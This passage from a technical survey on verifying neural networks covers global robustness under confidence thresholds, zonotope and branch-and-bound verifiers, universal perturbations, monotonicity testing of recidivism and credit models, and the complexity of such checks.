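for all inputs x and y: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then class(x) = class(y).

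This one-sided form ignores a pair only if the model is unsure about both inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider it too strict and put the threshold on both inputs:

for all inputs x and y: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ, then class(x) = class(y).

They give the example of a picture that a model classifies as a dog with 95% confidence and, after a change to a few pixels, as a cat with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the one-sided form but not the two-sided one. They argue that the change is harmless if the system rejects every answer below 80%, which is right because such a system never uses the class of a rejected answer. But if the system acts on every answer, whatever its confidence, an attacker can change what it does even when the model satisfies the two-sided form.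 Under either form, an attacker can still push a confident answer below the threshold, which may be a problem for a car that has to read a road sign.

The two-sided form is Leino and colleagues' definition, applied to a model that answers ⊥ whenever its confidence is τ or less. Leino and colleagues instead derive their rule for abstaining from how fast the scores can change, so it guarantees robustness by design. A confidence threshold has no such guarantee, so someone has to prove the property for each network by reasoning about two runs at once.

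### One model under each definition

The 2026 paper uses a simple model to show that the two-sided form is weaker. The model takes a number x, gives class A the score x and class B the score 0, and answers A when x is at least 0. The probability of A is eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which reaches 0.75 at x = ln 3, or about 1.10. The probability is therefore above 0.75 for A when x is above 1.10, and for B when x is below −1.10.

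Let τ be 0.75 and ε be 1.5. The two-sided form holds because two inputs with opposite confident answers are always more than 2 ln 3, or about 2.20, apart. The one-sided form fails because the model answers A at x = 1.1 with a confidence just above 75%, but answers B at x = −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, with a confidence of about 60%. At this threshold the one-sided form holds only up to ε = ln 3, half the distance that the two-sided form allows.

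The table keeps ε at 1.5 and shows what each definition takes on this model.

| Requirement | Two neighbours may have different classes | This model, with ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same class for all neighbours | Never | Fails |
| Abstain class | Never, but the model may decline to answer | Holds if the model abstains from −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Bound δ on score changes | Whenever the scores change by at most δ | Holds if δ is at least 1.5 |
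| Margin on one input | If neither has a margin of m or more | Holds if m is above 1.5 |
| Confidence threshold on one input | If neither is above τ | Holds if τ is at least about 0.82 |
| Confidence threshold on both inputs | If at least one is not above τ | Holds if τ is at least about 0.68 |

With two classes, margin and confidence determine each other, and a margin of 1.5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.82. With more classes, a confidence above 0.75 still implies a margin above ln 3, but a large margin no longer implies high confidence. If the highest of ten scores exceeds each of the other nine by 2, the margin is well above ln 3, but the confidence is only 0.45.

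### Thresholds that no input reaches

Suppose the example model only receives inputs between −1 and 1. Its confidence then never exceeds e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. If τ = 0.75, both threshold forms hold vacuously for every ε, because no input reaches the required confidence. They hold even for ε = 2, which makes all inputs neighbours, although the model classifies some inputs as A and others as B.

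Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe the same effect for margins. If an attacker may change every pixel to any value, no image is robust, but a smallest m still exists, just above the largest margin the network gives to any input. A reported bound is therefore informative only alongside that largest margin.

One input with a confidence above τ is enough to show that a proof is not entirely vacuous. In the 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues used a quick check to look for such inputs and found them for three of their four benchmarks. They found none for the aircraft collision network, but an untested input might still have a confidence above τ, so it is unclear whether their proofs for that network cover any input.

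Even when the definition covers only confident answers, the counterexample found may be a picture of noise. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) replaces "all inputs" with a random input from the data and bounds the probability that a confident answer is not robust. Bounding only the probability that an input is both confident and not robust would not be enough, because that probability is zero at any confidence threshold that no input reaches. The paper therefore divides a bound on that probability by a lower bound on how often confident inputs occur. For example, if at most 1 input in 10,000 is both confident and not robust, and at least 1 in 100 is confident, then at most 1% of confident answers are not robust. The paper gives no such guarantee for confidence levels too high to occur often enough in its sample.

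A threshold can also be too low. With two classes, the confidence is above 0.5 unless the scores are exactly equal, so the one-sided form with τ = 0.5 brings back the collapse. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues reported that networks predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 and whether a law student passes the bar exam were globally robust for confidence values above 0.5. Read literally, this means each network gives the same answer to everyone with the same categorical features. Their accuracies of 77% and 94% do not rule this out, because always giving the most common answer also scores well if that answer is common enough.

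### When confidence is badly calibrated

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. None of the threshold definitions requires calibration. They refer only to the model's own confidence scores, which a developer can change without changing any of its decisions.

In the example, doubling the scores to 2x and 0 leaves every class unchanged, but the model now reaches 75% confidence at x = 0.55. It confidently assigns the inputs 0.6 and −0.6 to different classes, so both threshold forms fail for τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. Halving the original scores moves the 75% point to x = 2.20, and both forms hold. The original model satisfied only the two-sided form, so three models that make identical decisions get three different results. Rescaling the scores does not change the result of the abstention rule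 of Leino and colleagues, because the bounds Kᵢ scale with them. However, doubling the scores raises the smallest margin of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen from 1.5 to 3.

An underconfident model can therefore pass easily while its guarantee covers few inputs. If an overconfident model passes, its guarantee covers many inputs, but more of its confident answers are wrong than the threshold suggests, and the proof shows only that those answers are stable. A common way to correct calibration is to divide all scores by a constant after training, but this requires repeating the proof or converting the threshold.

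Good calibration on test data does not fully solve the problem either. Calibration is an average over the inputs the model usually receives, but a global requirement also covers images of pure noise, which have no correct class and so no accuracy for the confidence to match.

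## Proving robustness for all pairs of inputs

To prove global robustness with a confidence threshold, a verifier has to compare two runs and deal with the softmax function, whose exponentials many verifiers cannot handle. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues presented the first automated method for such properties. In June 2026 Athavale and colleagues published a second method, with a tool called TwoSafe, that works on much larger networks because it tracks the difference between the two runs.

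### Two copies and an existing verifier

The 2024 method relies on Marabou, a complete verifier that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints. The constraints may contain linear formulas and functions made of straight pieces, such as max(0, a). Athavale and colleagues give Marabou two copies of the network and ask for a pair of inputs that meets three conditions:

- the inputs differ by at most ε in every feature,
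- the confidence on the first input is above τ,
- the two inputs get different classes.

If no such pair exists, the network is globally robust in the one-sided sense, where the threshold applies to only one input. Marabou cannot express the condition "different classes", so the method runs a separate query for each class the first input might get.

The confidence condition is harder to handle. The softmax probability of a class equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the class's score minus a smoothed maximum of the other scores (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). With n classes, the smoothed maximum lies between the largest of the other scores and that score plus ln(n − 1). Replacing it with these limits gives an upper and a lower bound on the probability. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) is still not piecewise linear, so the method approximates it with 35 line segments.

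With two classes there is only one other score, so the bounds coincide and only the small error from the segments remains. With more classes, the bounds can differ by up to (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0.17 for three classes and 0.33 for five. To certify a threshold of 0.95 for a five-class network, the method therefore has to prove the property for every input whose approximate confidence exceeds about 0.6. This proof may fail even if the network is robust at 0.95.

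Athavale and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 applicants for bank credit and label each a good or bad risk. The network classified 71% of cases correctly. Marabou found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7 and proofs for thresholds above 0.75, even at the largest distance tried, ε = 1. A binary search took 45 seconds to find the lowest provable threshold, which was 0.75 to the nearest 0.05.

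They describe the network as robust at this threshold for all input distances. If that is literally true, the proof is vacuous, because no input has a confidence above 0.75. If one did, the network would have to give every other input the same class, since all pairs of inputs would count as neighbours. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes. Whether ε = 1 already makes all inputs neighbours depends on how they scaled the features.

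The same method can check fairness if the input relation requires a sensitive attribute to differ while the other features match within a tolerance. Athavale and colleagues tested whether a change of ethnicity could change the class predicted by a three-class network trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. At a confidence threshold of 0.99, Marabou found a counterexample in 26 seconds. At 0.999, it proved that none exists, which took almost three hours. The actual network's confidence on the counterexample was 0.969, below the threshold in the query because the query approximates softmax. The network is therefore fair in this sense above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and the method cannot decide whether it is fair at thresholds in between.

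### Why it helps to track the difference

The small network from the section on local robustness shows why two separate copies of a network are hard to reason about. Its two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), and its output is their sum. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1, and a second input (y₁, y₂) differs from (x₁, x₂) by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The problem is to find how much the output can change between the two inputs.

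The output equals x₁ plus the larger of x₁ and x₂. Each term changes by at most 0.1, so the output changes by at most 0.2.

Interval bounds on a single run put the first unit between 0 and 2, the second between 0 and 1, and the output between 0 and 3. The same bounds hold for the other run. Subtracting one output interval from the other shows only that the change in output lies between −3 and 3, because the calculation doesn't take into account that the inputs are close.

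A verifier can instead follow the change itself through the network. If x₁ and x₂ each change by at most 0.1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each change by at most 0.2. The function max(0, a) never makes a change larger, so each unit also changes by at most 0.2, and the output by at most 0.4. This bound takes no more work to compute than the other one and is less than a seventh as large.

### Zonotopes for two nearby inputs

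The bound of 0.4 is still twice the true value, because intervals do not record that both units depend on the same inputs. A zonotope does. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of a few shared variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. For one run of the example, the inputs are

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5b.

The first unit is then exactly 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b. The second unit receives v = 0.5a − 0.5b, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the unit can be on or off. On that range, max(0, v) lies between 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5. The zonotope therefore replaces it with 0.5v + 0.25 + 0.25c, where c is a new variable that stands for the unknown error. The output becomes 1.25 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.25c, which lies between 0 and 2.5. (In their own account of this example, Athavale and colleagues use a band twice as wide and get 0 to 3.)

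For a pair of runs, the variables must also express that the inputs are close. Athavale and colleagues describe several simple encodings that fail. If both runs use the same a, the two inputs are always identical, so the verifier would miss every real counterexample. If each run has its own variables, nothing keeps the inputs close. If the second input is the first plus a change of up to 0.1, it can range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report counterexamples outside the permitted inputs.

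TwoSafe gives the runs one shared variable s and one private variable each, p and q. In the example, the first number of each input is

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05p and y₁ = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05q.

The shared part ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, and each run can move up to 0.05 away from it. The two numbers therefore stay between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Every permitted pair can also be encoded this way. For example, s = −1, p = −1 and q = 1 give 0 and 0.1. Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the encoding covers exactly the permitted pairs.

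TwoSafe then computes three zonotopes side by side, one for each run and one for the difference between them. If we only subtract the zonotopes of the two runs, the shared parts cancel, but each run still has its own error variable c for the second unit, and the bound on the change in the output is 0.7. In the difference zonotope, the inputs to that unit differ by some d between −0.2 and 0.2, so its outputs differ by 0.5d, plus or minus 0.1. This lowers the bound to 0.3.

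At the last layer, TwoSafe considers every ordered pair of different classes (20 pairs for a network with five classes). For each pair, it checks whether the first run could put one class ahead of all others by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)) while the second run puts the other class ahead by the same margin. These conditions are linear, so a standard solver can decide whether the zonotopes allow them. Any class with a confidence above τ leads by at least this margin, so TwoSafe can prove the requirement on confidence by proving one on margins, without computing exponentials. For the one-sided form, the second run only needs to have a different class on top.

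If the solver finds a candidate pair, TwoSafe runs the real network on it. If the violation is real, the search ends. Otherwise, TwoSafe splits the region and tries again. It splits the range of s or of a private variable, because cutting both inputs' ranges at 0.5 would lose pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52. In the example, the two halves of s cover inputs from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, and every permitted pair lies entirely in at least one of them.

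### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks, with a limit of two hours per check. Law predicts whether a law student will pass the bar exam. LHC sorts particles at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. ACAS Xu advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and HAR recognises activities such as walking from sensor readings. They tried thresholds starting at 0.6, and the table shows the lowest one at which each form of the property held.

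| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | ε | One-sided form proved from | Two-sided form proved from | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) | Proved both at 0.6 |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) | Spurious counterexamples; time-out at 0.99 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) | Spurious counterexamples or time-out |
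| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) | Out of memory |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) | Out of memory |

All the counterexamples that the 2024 method reported here were spurious, meaning that the pairs break the property only in the approximated network. LHC and ACAS Xu have five classes, so the error in the method's softmax bounds is large. Athavale and colleagues put that error at up to 0.40, though the formula in the 2024 paper gives 0.33.

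The two papers also give different sizes for the earlier networks. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues reported up to 50 neurons, whereas the 2026 paper gives a limit of 15 hidden units. The higher figure may include inputs and outputs, but neither paper explains the difference. By either figure, HAR is at least ten times as large as the earlier networks.

The size of a network did not determine how hard it was for TwoSafe to check. HAR has the most inputs and hidden units, but all of its proofs took seconds and needed no splitting. It was trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero and had already helped with other verification problems. ACAS Xu is smaller but has six hidden layers, and proving the two-sided form at a threshold of 0.6 took 168,798 splits. Higher thresholds were easier because they leave fewer pairs to rule out. At 0.99, the proof for the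 same network took 2,838 splits and about two and a half minutes.

On HAR with ε = 0.01, which is 1/200 of each sensor's range, TwoSafe proved the two-sided form at a threshold of 0.9 but ran out of time on the one-sided form. At 0.6 it found a real counterexample to the two-sided form, which is also a counterexample to the one-sided form. At 0.7 and 0.8 it reached no answer for either form.

For Law, LHC and HAR, the proofs cover the whole normalised range of inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs cover an interval of width 1 for two inputs but only 0.05 to 0.08 for the other three. As the previous section explained, they may also be vacuous.

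### Splitting on the change instead of the unit

TwoSafe splits the inputs, but branch and bound can also split on hidden units. With two runs, one option is to split on whether a unit's input is larger in the first run or in the second. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (August 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that does this.

In the small network, let d again be the change in the input to the second unit. If d is positive, the unit's output rises by between 0 and d. The total change is then at least the change in x₁ + x₂, which is no less than −0.2. It is at most that change plus d, which equals twice the change in x₁ and so is no more than 0.2. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative d. Splitting on the sign of d therefore tightens the bound from 0.3 to the exact value, 0.2. Splitting on whether the unit is on in the first run, as a verifier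 for single runs would, still leaves a range from −0.3 to 0.2 in both cases.

The tests covered 817 problems on five sets of networks with up to about 9,500 units. RaVeN, an earlier method that tracks differences but does not split, settled 115 of them. Of the rest, SABRE settled 204, two versions that split on units of single runs settled 93 and 98, and a version that picked differences to split on at random settled 116. On CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the single-run versions did better, settling 28 and 31 problems against SABRE's 23. Their lead came from the smallest changes, 1/256 per colour value, and SABRE was ahead for changes of 3/256.

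SABRE is sound but not complete. Knowing which run gives a unit the larger input does not determine whether the unit is on, so SABRE's bounds can still be loose even after every possible split.

These results are not directly comparable with those of TwoSafe. SABRE bounds how far an output score can change, without reference to classes or confidence. For images, its proofs also cover only the pairs inside a small box around one chosen picture, at most 12/256 from it in each colour value.

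### Networks made of logic gates

Another option is to choose a model that is easier to check. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained networks whose units are two-input logic gates such as AND and XOR. Two copies of such a network translate directly into a Boolean formula, and a SAT solver can search for a pair of inputs that makes it true. The confidence in a class is its share of the output bits that are on, so the formula doesn't have to approximate softmax.

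Kresse and colleagues tested fairness towards gender, ethnicity and age on German Credit, COMPAS and three other data sets. For a COMPAS network with three layers of 300 gates, every query took less than 10 seconds. They also searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which each network was fair, with a limit of eight hours. The search finished for all networks except the German Credit ones with more than 100 gates per layer. For each threshold, they confirmed that some input reaches that confidence, so the result is not entirely vacuous.

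The drawback is that the input is coarser. Each number enters the network as one of at most 20 ranges, or five for German Credit, and ε counts steps between ranges. A proof therefore treats two incomes in the same range as identical.

### Sampling instead of covering every pair

All of these methods have to handle the whole network, which limits the size of network they can verify. Blohm and colleagues, whose probabilistic guarantee the previous section introduced, avoid this limit by testing a random sample of inputs. For each input, they record the model's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different class, which any local robustness checker can measure. If no sampled input has both a confidence of at least κ and a neighbour of a different class closer than ρ, inputs with both properties are probably rare in the data as a whole.

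If κ and ρ are fixed in advance and at least 1 input in 1,000 is confident but not robust, a random sample of about 4,600 inputs has at most a 1% chance of missing all such inputs. Blohm and colleagues use a larger sample so that the guarantee holds for all values of ρ and for all confidence levels that occur often enough in the data. The required sample size does not depend on the number of inputs, classes or units, because each sampled input contributes only two numbers, its confidence and its distance.

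The guarantee assumes that the local checker is accurate. An attack that searches for nearby counterexamples works on large networks, but it may miss one and report too large a distance. The result would then describe only how well the model resists that attack. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the sample, although it extends to a different source if there is a known bound on how far the two differ. A proof by TwoSafe needs neither assumption, but it must also rule out counterexamples among inputs that never occur.

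### One change applied to many inputs

Global robustness compares two inputs that a verifier may choose freely. A different relational question concerns an attacker who wants a single change that works on many pictures, such as one pattern to overlay on every image from a camera. Researchers call it a universal adversarial perturbation. Take k fixed inputs x₁, …, xₖ with their correct classes. The requirement is:

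for all changes v: if ‖v‖ ≤ ε, then class(xᵢ + v) is correct for at least one i.

A counterexample is one change that makes the model wrong on all k inputs. Demonstrating one takes k runs, so the absence of such a change is a k-safety property. The verifier needs k copies of the network but searches over only one change, since the original inputs are constants.

Checking each input separately can fail to prove a joint requirement that holds. Suppose a model reads one number and answers A if it is at least 0 and B otherwise, and that the correct answers for 0.05 and −0.05 are A and B. The joint requirement is that no single change v of size at most ε = 0.1, added to both inputs, flips both answers. Neither input is locally robust, since subtracting 0.1 flips the first answer and adding 0.1 flips the second. But the first flips only if v is below −0.05 and the second only if v is at least 0.05,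 so no single change flips both and the joint requirement holds.

RaVeN, the method SABRE starts from, handles this problem by tracking differences between the runs. RABBit, which Tarun Suresh, Debangshu Banerjee and Gagandeep Singh presented in 2024, adds branch and bound, splitting on units of the separate runs. Both methods give guarantees only for the chosen k pictures, whereas global robustness also covers pairs that were not chosen in advance.

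### Writing the query in a common format

Each of these tools states its property in its own way, which makes it hard to run them on the same problems. *VNN-LIB 2.0*, from May 2026, specifies a common language that can express them. The following query asks whether the output of the small network can change by more than 0.25:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
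  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0) (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 1.0) (>= U[1] 0.0) (<= U[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= (- X[0] U[0]) 0.1) (<= (- U[0] X[0]) 0.1)))
(assert (and (<= (- X[1] U[1]) 0.1) (<= (- U[1] X[1]) 0.1)))
(assert (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.25))
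```

The query describes a counterexample, so proving robustness means showing that no values satisfy it. The last line covers only the case where the first run has the larger output, which is enough because the two runs are interchangeable. No counterexample exists here, since the true limit is 0.2. A verifier with the zonotope bound of 0.3 would have to split at least once to prove this.

The line `(equal-to f)` marks the second declared network as identical to the first. This lets the verifier transfer bounds from one copy to the other, which it could not do when users merged the copies into one model file. The language can also express a change shared by k inputs, using k declarations and equations that make each input differ from its original by the same amount.

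Confidence is harder to express, because the language has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no exponentials. If the model file computes the probabilities, a query can use them directly. Otherwise, the query can replace the confidence threshold with a condition on the margin between scores, as TwoSafe does internally.

The type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as if it computed with exact numbers. With `float32` instead, the query is about the rounded 32-bit arithmetic that the computer performs.

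## Monotonicity in recidivism and credit models

Monotonicity is the requirement that raising a chosen feature, while the others stay fixed, never lowers the output. For example, a longer criminal record must not lower a person's predicted risk of reoffending. Let M be the set of chosen features. The requirement is:

for all inputs x and y: if xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every feature i in M and xⱼ = yⱼ for every other feature j, then f(x) ≤ f(y).

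If increasing a feature should lower the output, as higher income should lower the risk of default, the developer reverses the feature's sign. The output can be a number or a class from an ordered list, such as low, medium and high risk. Monotonicity is undefined for classes without an order, such as cat and dog.

Like global robustness, monotonicity is a 2-safety property over the whole input space, but as noted earlier, the chain argument does not force a monotone model to be constant. Ten small steps connect a person with 2 convictions to one with 12, and together they require f(2) ≤ f(3) ≤ … ≤ f(12), so the predicted risk can rise at every step. A chain forces outputs to be equal only if it can return to its starting point, which is impossible when every step adds a conviction.

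If adding one conviction never lowers a model's score, adding several never does either, so only single-conviction increases need testing. If f(2) is greater than f(12), the score must fall at some single step in between, and a few runs on intermediate records will find such a step. An increase in several features can likewise be checked by raising them one at a time, provided that the records in between are valid inputs.

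### Testing a recidivism model

Nobody knows the right risk score for a particular defendant, so a tester cannot compare the model's output with the correct one. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed for ordinary software in 1998, avoids this problem. The tester transforms an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, if a database query returns 50 rows, the same query with one condition removed must return at least 50.

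Christakis and colleagues built this method into NOMOS and used it on models that they had trained on the COMPAS data. (They did not test the commercial COMPAS tool.) Their specification for felonies amounts to the following steps:

1. Pick a random person from the test data.
2. Add a random whole number from 1 to 10 to the person's felony count.
3. Make a second record with the new count and no other change.
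4. Start again if the new count is above 20.
5. Run the model on both records. It returns 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 2 for high.
6. Report a violation if the second output is lower than the first.

Steps 1 to 4 implement the input relation, and step 6 implements the output relation. If the model rates a person with 2 felonies "medium" and the same person with 5 felonies "low", the two records are a counterexample to monotonicity.

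The study covered 32 properties of models for tabular records, images, speech, hotel reviews and two simulated control tasks. Of these, 22 concerned single features in the COMPAS and German Credit data. For both data sets, Christakis and colleagues tested a small neural network and a decision tree, which classifies a record through a series of yes-or-no checks on its features. They ran 5,000 tests per property with each of 10 random seeds. For 26 of the 32 properties, they found at least one model that violated the property.

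The table gives the average number of distinct violations in 5,000 tests for eight of the COMPAS properties. The risk must not fall when an input count goes up, or rise when one goes down.

| Change to the record | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| More felonies | 42.9 | 3.5 |
| Fewer felonies | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| More misdemeanours | 619.7 | 0.0 |
| Fewer misdemeanours | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| More prior offences | 0.5 | 90.0 |
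| Fewer prior offences | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| More offences of other kinds | 289.0 | 91.1 |
| Fewer offences of other kinds | 3.0 | 8.0 |

When the number of misdemeanours rose, the neural network lowered the predicted risk in about one test in eight, while the decision tree never did. The network classified 74% of cases correctly and the tree 72%, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal this difference. However, the tree broke the monotonicity rule on prior offences far more often than the network. On German Credit, the tree also sometimes approved a larger loan after rejecting a smaller one for the same person (122.3 violations), which the network never did in the tests.

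A tree that never splits on misdemeanours would also produce zeros in those rows. Christakis and colleagues did not report whether this was the reason, but they found the same effect elsewhere. Six of the 32 properties held in all tests. For four of them, the features involved almost never affected any output, so the models satisfied these properties vacuously. For the other two, Christakis and colleagues think the training data were enough for the models to learn the rules.

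The number of violations found depends on the test procedure as well as on the model. "More misdemeanours must not lower the risk" and "fewer misdemeanours must not raise it" are the same requirement, because any pair of records that breaks one breaks the other when the records are swapped. But the tests found 619.7 violations of the first and 4.0 of the second, probably because each test starts from a real record. Adding up to ten misdemeanours produces records unlike any in the training data, whereas removing some is possible only for people who have some. "Fewer felonies" is one of the six properties that survived the tests, but both models violate it as a requirement on all records, since each broke "more felonies".

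Finding no violations is also weaker than a proof. If 5,000 independent tests find none, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of the pairs the procedure generates are violations. This bound doesn't cover pairs the procedure never generates, such as those that start from a person unlike anyone in the test data.

The lunar-lander property compares ten games with ten easier ones. Its mirrored version requires that raising the ground not increase the number of successful landings. The lander violated the original property in 124.5 of 5,000 tests and the mirrored version in 3,334.5.

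Christakis and colleagues then used the violations to improve the lander. They tested it at regular intervals during training, collected the starting positions that led to violations, and started more and more of the practice games from those positions. They trained ten landers this way and ten in the usual way, and compared them in pairs. The best lander from the new method had fewer violations in eight pairs and tied in the other two. The new method also reached a higher maximum reward in nine pairs.

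### Cheaper and better-aimed tests

Testing a neural network against one property took 5 to 20 minutes, and at least 93% of that time went to running the model. The cost of running the model matters more for commercial language models, because their providers charge for every call. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presented LAZ, an extension of NOMOS that skips runs whose output cannot change the verdict.

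A monotonicity test can often skip its second run. If the original record gets "low", the record with more felonies cannot get a lower rating, so the test passes without a second run. If the program runs the record with more felonies first, it can skip the original whenever the first result is "high". The better order depends on how often the model gives each answer, so LAZ tries all orders on a tenth of the tests and uses the fastest for the rest.

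The same reasoning applies to tests with many runs. Suppose that after 15 of the 20 lunar-lander games, the lander has won six of the original games and two of the easier ones. Only three easier games remain, so it can win at most five easier games in total. The test has already failed, so LAZ skips the last five games.

LAZ was faster than NOMOS on 31 of the 32 specifications and 2% slower on the other. The median gain was 33% and the largest 60%, and both tools found the same number of violations. LAZ skipped 26.7% of the runs on COMPAS and 34.2% on German Credit. No tool of this kind can skip more than half the runs in a two-run test, because it must always execute the first run.

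In his doctoral thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, Enişer (2025) extended NOMOS to models that translate programs between programming languages, and found violations among 38 properties. One property is that renaming a function's parameter must not change how many parameters the translated function takes.

Even many random tests can miss rare violations, so *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) targets its search. It runs the model on random inputs and trains a second, simpler model to imitate it. A solver then searches the simpler model for inputs that violate the requirement, and the tool tries these inputs on the original model. If the original model meets the requirement on them, the tool adds them to the simpler model's training data and searches again. Arnab Sharma and Heike Wehrheim introduced this approach in 2020 to test monotonicity, and it found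 violations in classifiers designed to be monotone.

### How hard a proof is

A proof of monotonicity has to cover every pair of records. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network, one whose units compute max(0, a), is monotone in a given feature is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a pair of records for which the output falls as the feature rises. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. As with local robustness, all known methods that always reach a correct answer can take exponential time in the worst case.

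Wurm's proof turns a classic hard problem into a question about monotonicity. The classic problem is whether a logical formula can be true, such as "(a or b) and not a". For any such formula, Wurm builds a network g with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

- The statement "a" gets the value 2z − 1, where z is the input for a, and "not a" gets 1 − 2z. Values below 0 become 0.
- Each bracket gets the sum of its parts, but at most 1.
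- The output g is the amount by which the sum of all the brackets exceeds the number of brackets minus one, or 0 if it does not exceed it.

For "(a or b) and not a", setting a to 0 and b to 1 gives both parts the value 1, so g is 2 − 1 = 1. For "a and not a", only one of the two parts can be above 0 at a time, so the sum never exceeds 1 and g is 0 for every input. In general, g reaches 1 for some input if the formula can be true and is 0 everywhere otherwise.

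Wurm then adds another input t, also between 0 and 1, and a final unit that computes max(0, g − t). If g is always 0, the output is always 0, which is monotone in t. If g is 1 for some input, the output there falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. The new network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula can never be true, so a fast way to check monotonicity would also be a fast way to check whether such formulas can be true.

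Wurm's *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already shown that the problem is co-NP-complete. The 2026 paper gives a more direct construction and shows that networks with smooth sigmoid units are at least as hard to check, and probably harder. This helps explain why existing monotonicity checkers either accept only piecewise-linear networks or are incomplete.

Checking that a network's output stays in a given range for all inputs in a region, a one-run property, is also co-NP-complete. So comparing two runs does not move the problem into a harder class, and existing verifiers can in principle handle it. Wurm cautions that this equates only the difficulty of the two checks, not their meaning. Even the comparison of difficulty is rough, because the second copy of the network doubles the number of undecided units. Going from 20 to 40 undecided units raises the number of on-off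 combinations from about a million to about a trillion.

Checking slopes is one way to avoid the second copy. A ReLU network computes a linear function for each combination of units that are on or off, so it is monotone in a feature if the slope for that feature is never negative. The small network from earlier sections has units max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂) and inputs between 0 and 1. Its slope for x₂ is 1 when the second unit is off and 1 − 1 = 0 when it is on, and its slope for x₁ is 1 or 2, so the output never falls when either input rises.

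### Networks that are monotone by design

Wurm considers it reasonable to avoid the check by building networks that are monotone by design. The oldest method uses only nonnegative weights and units whose output never falls when their input rises. Each step of the calculation then preserves order, so the whole network does too. A network can be monotone without meeting these conditions, as the small network is despite its negative weight.

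This guarantee can also hold after rounding. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a rounded sum cannot fall when one of its terms rises, provided the computer adds the terms in the same order in both runs. Similarly, the rounded product of a number and a positive weight cannot fall when the number rises. Functions that combine several rounded quantities need more care, as the earlier example of x/(|x| + 1) shows.

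A more serious limitation is that, with ReLU units, such a network can only represent convex functions, whose slope in any direction never decreases. For example, in a repaired version of the toy loan model, the score is zero up to an income of 20, rises to 30 points at an income of 50 and then stays there. This score is monotone, but a ReLU network without negative weights cannot compute it, because the slope returns to zero at 50. Sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, allow the slope to both increase and decrease, but they slow training and their outputs cannot rise beyond a fixed limit.

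Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that it is enough to alternate max(0, a) with its mirror image, min(0, a). The repaired score, for example, is

30 + min(0, max(0, x − 20) − 30),

where x is the income and no quantity has a negative weight. At an income of 40, the inner part is 20 and the score is 30 − 10 = 20. At 75, the inner part is 55 and the score is 30, so the applicant whom the original toy model rejected now gets the loan. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers of this kind can match any monotone function at any finite set of points.

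They also remove the restriction on the weights. In their design, a positive weight w contributes w × max(0, a), while a negative weight contributes w × max(0, −a). With w = −2, the contribution is −4 at a = −2 and 0 at a = 0 or above, so it never falls as a increases, even though the weight is negative. The network therefore stays monotone whatever values the weights take during training.

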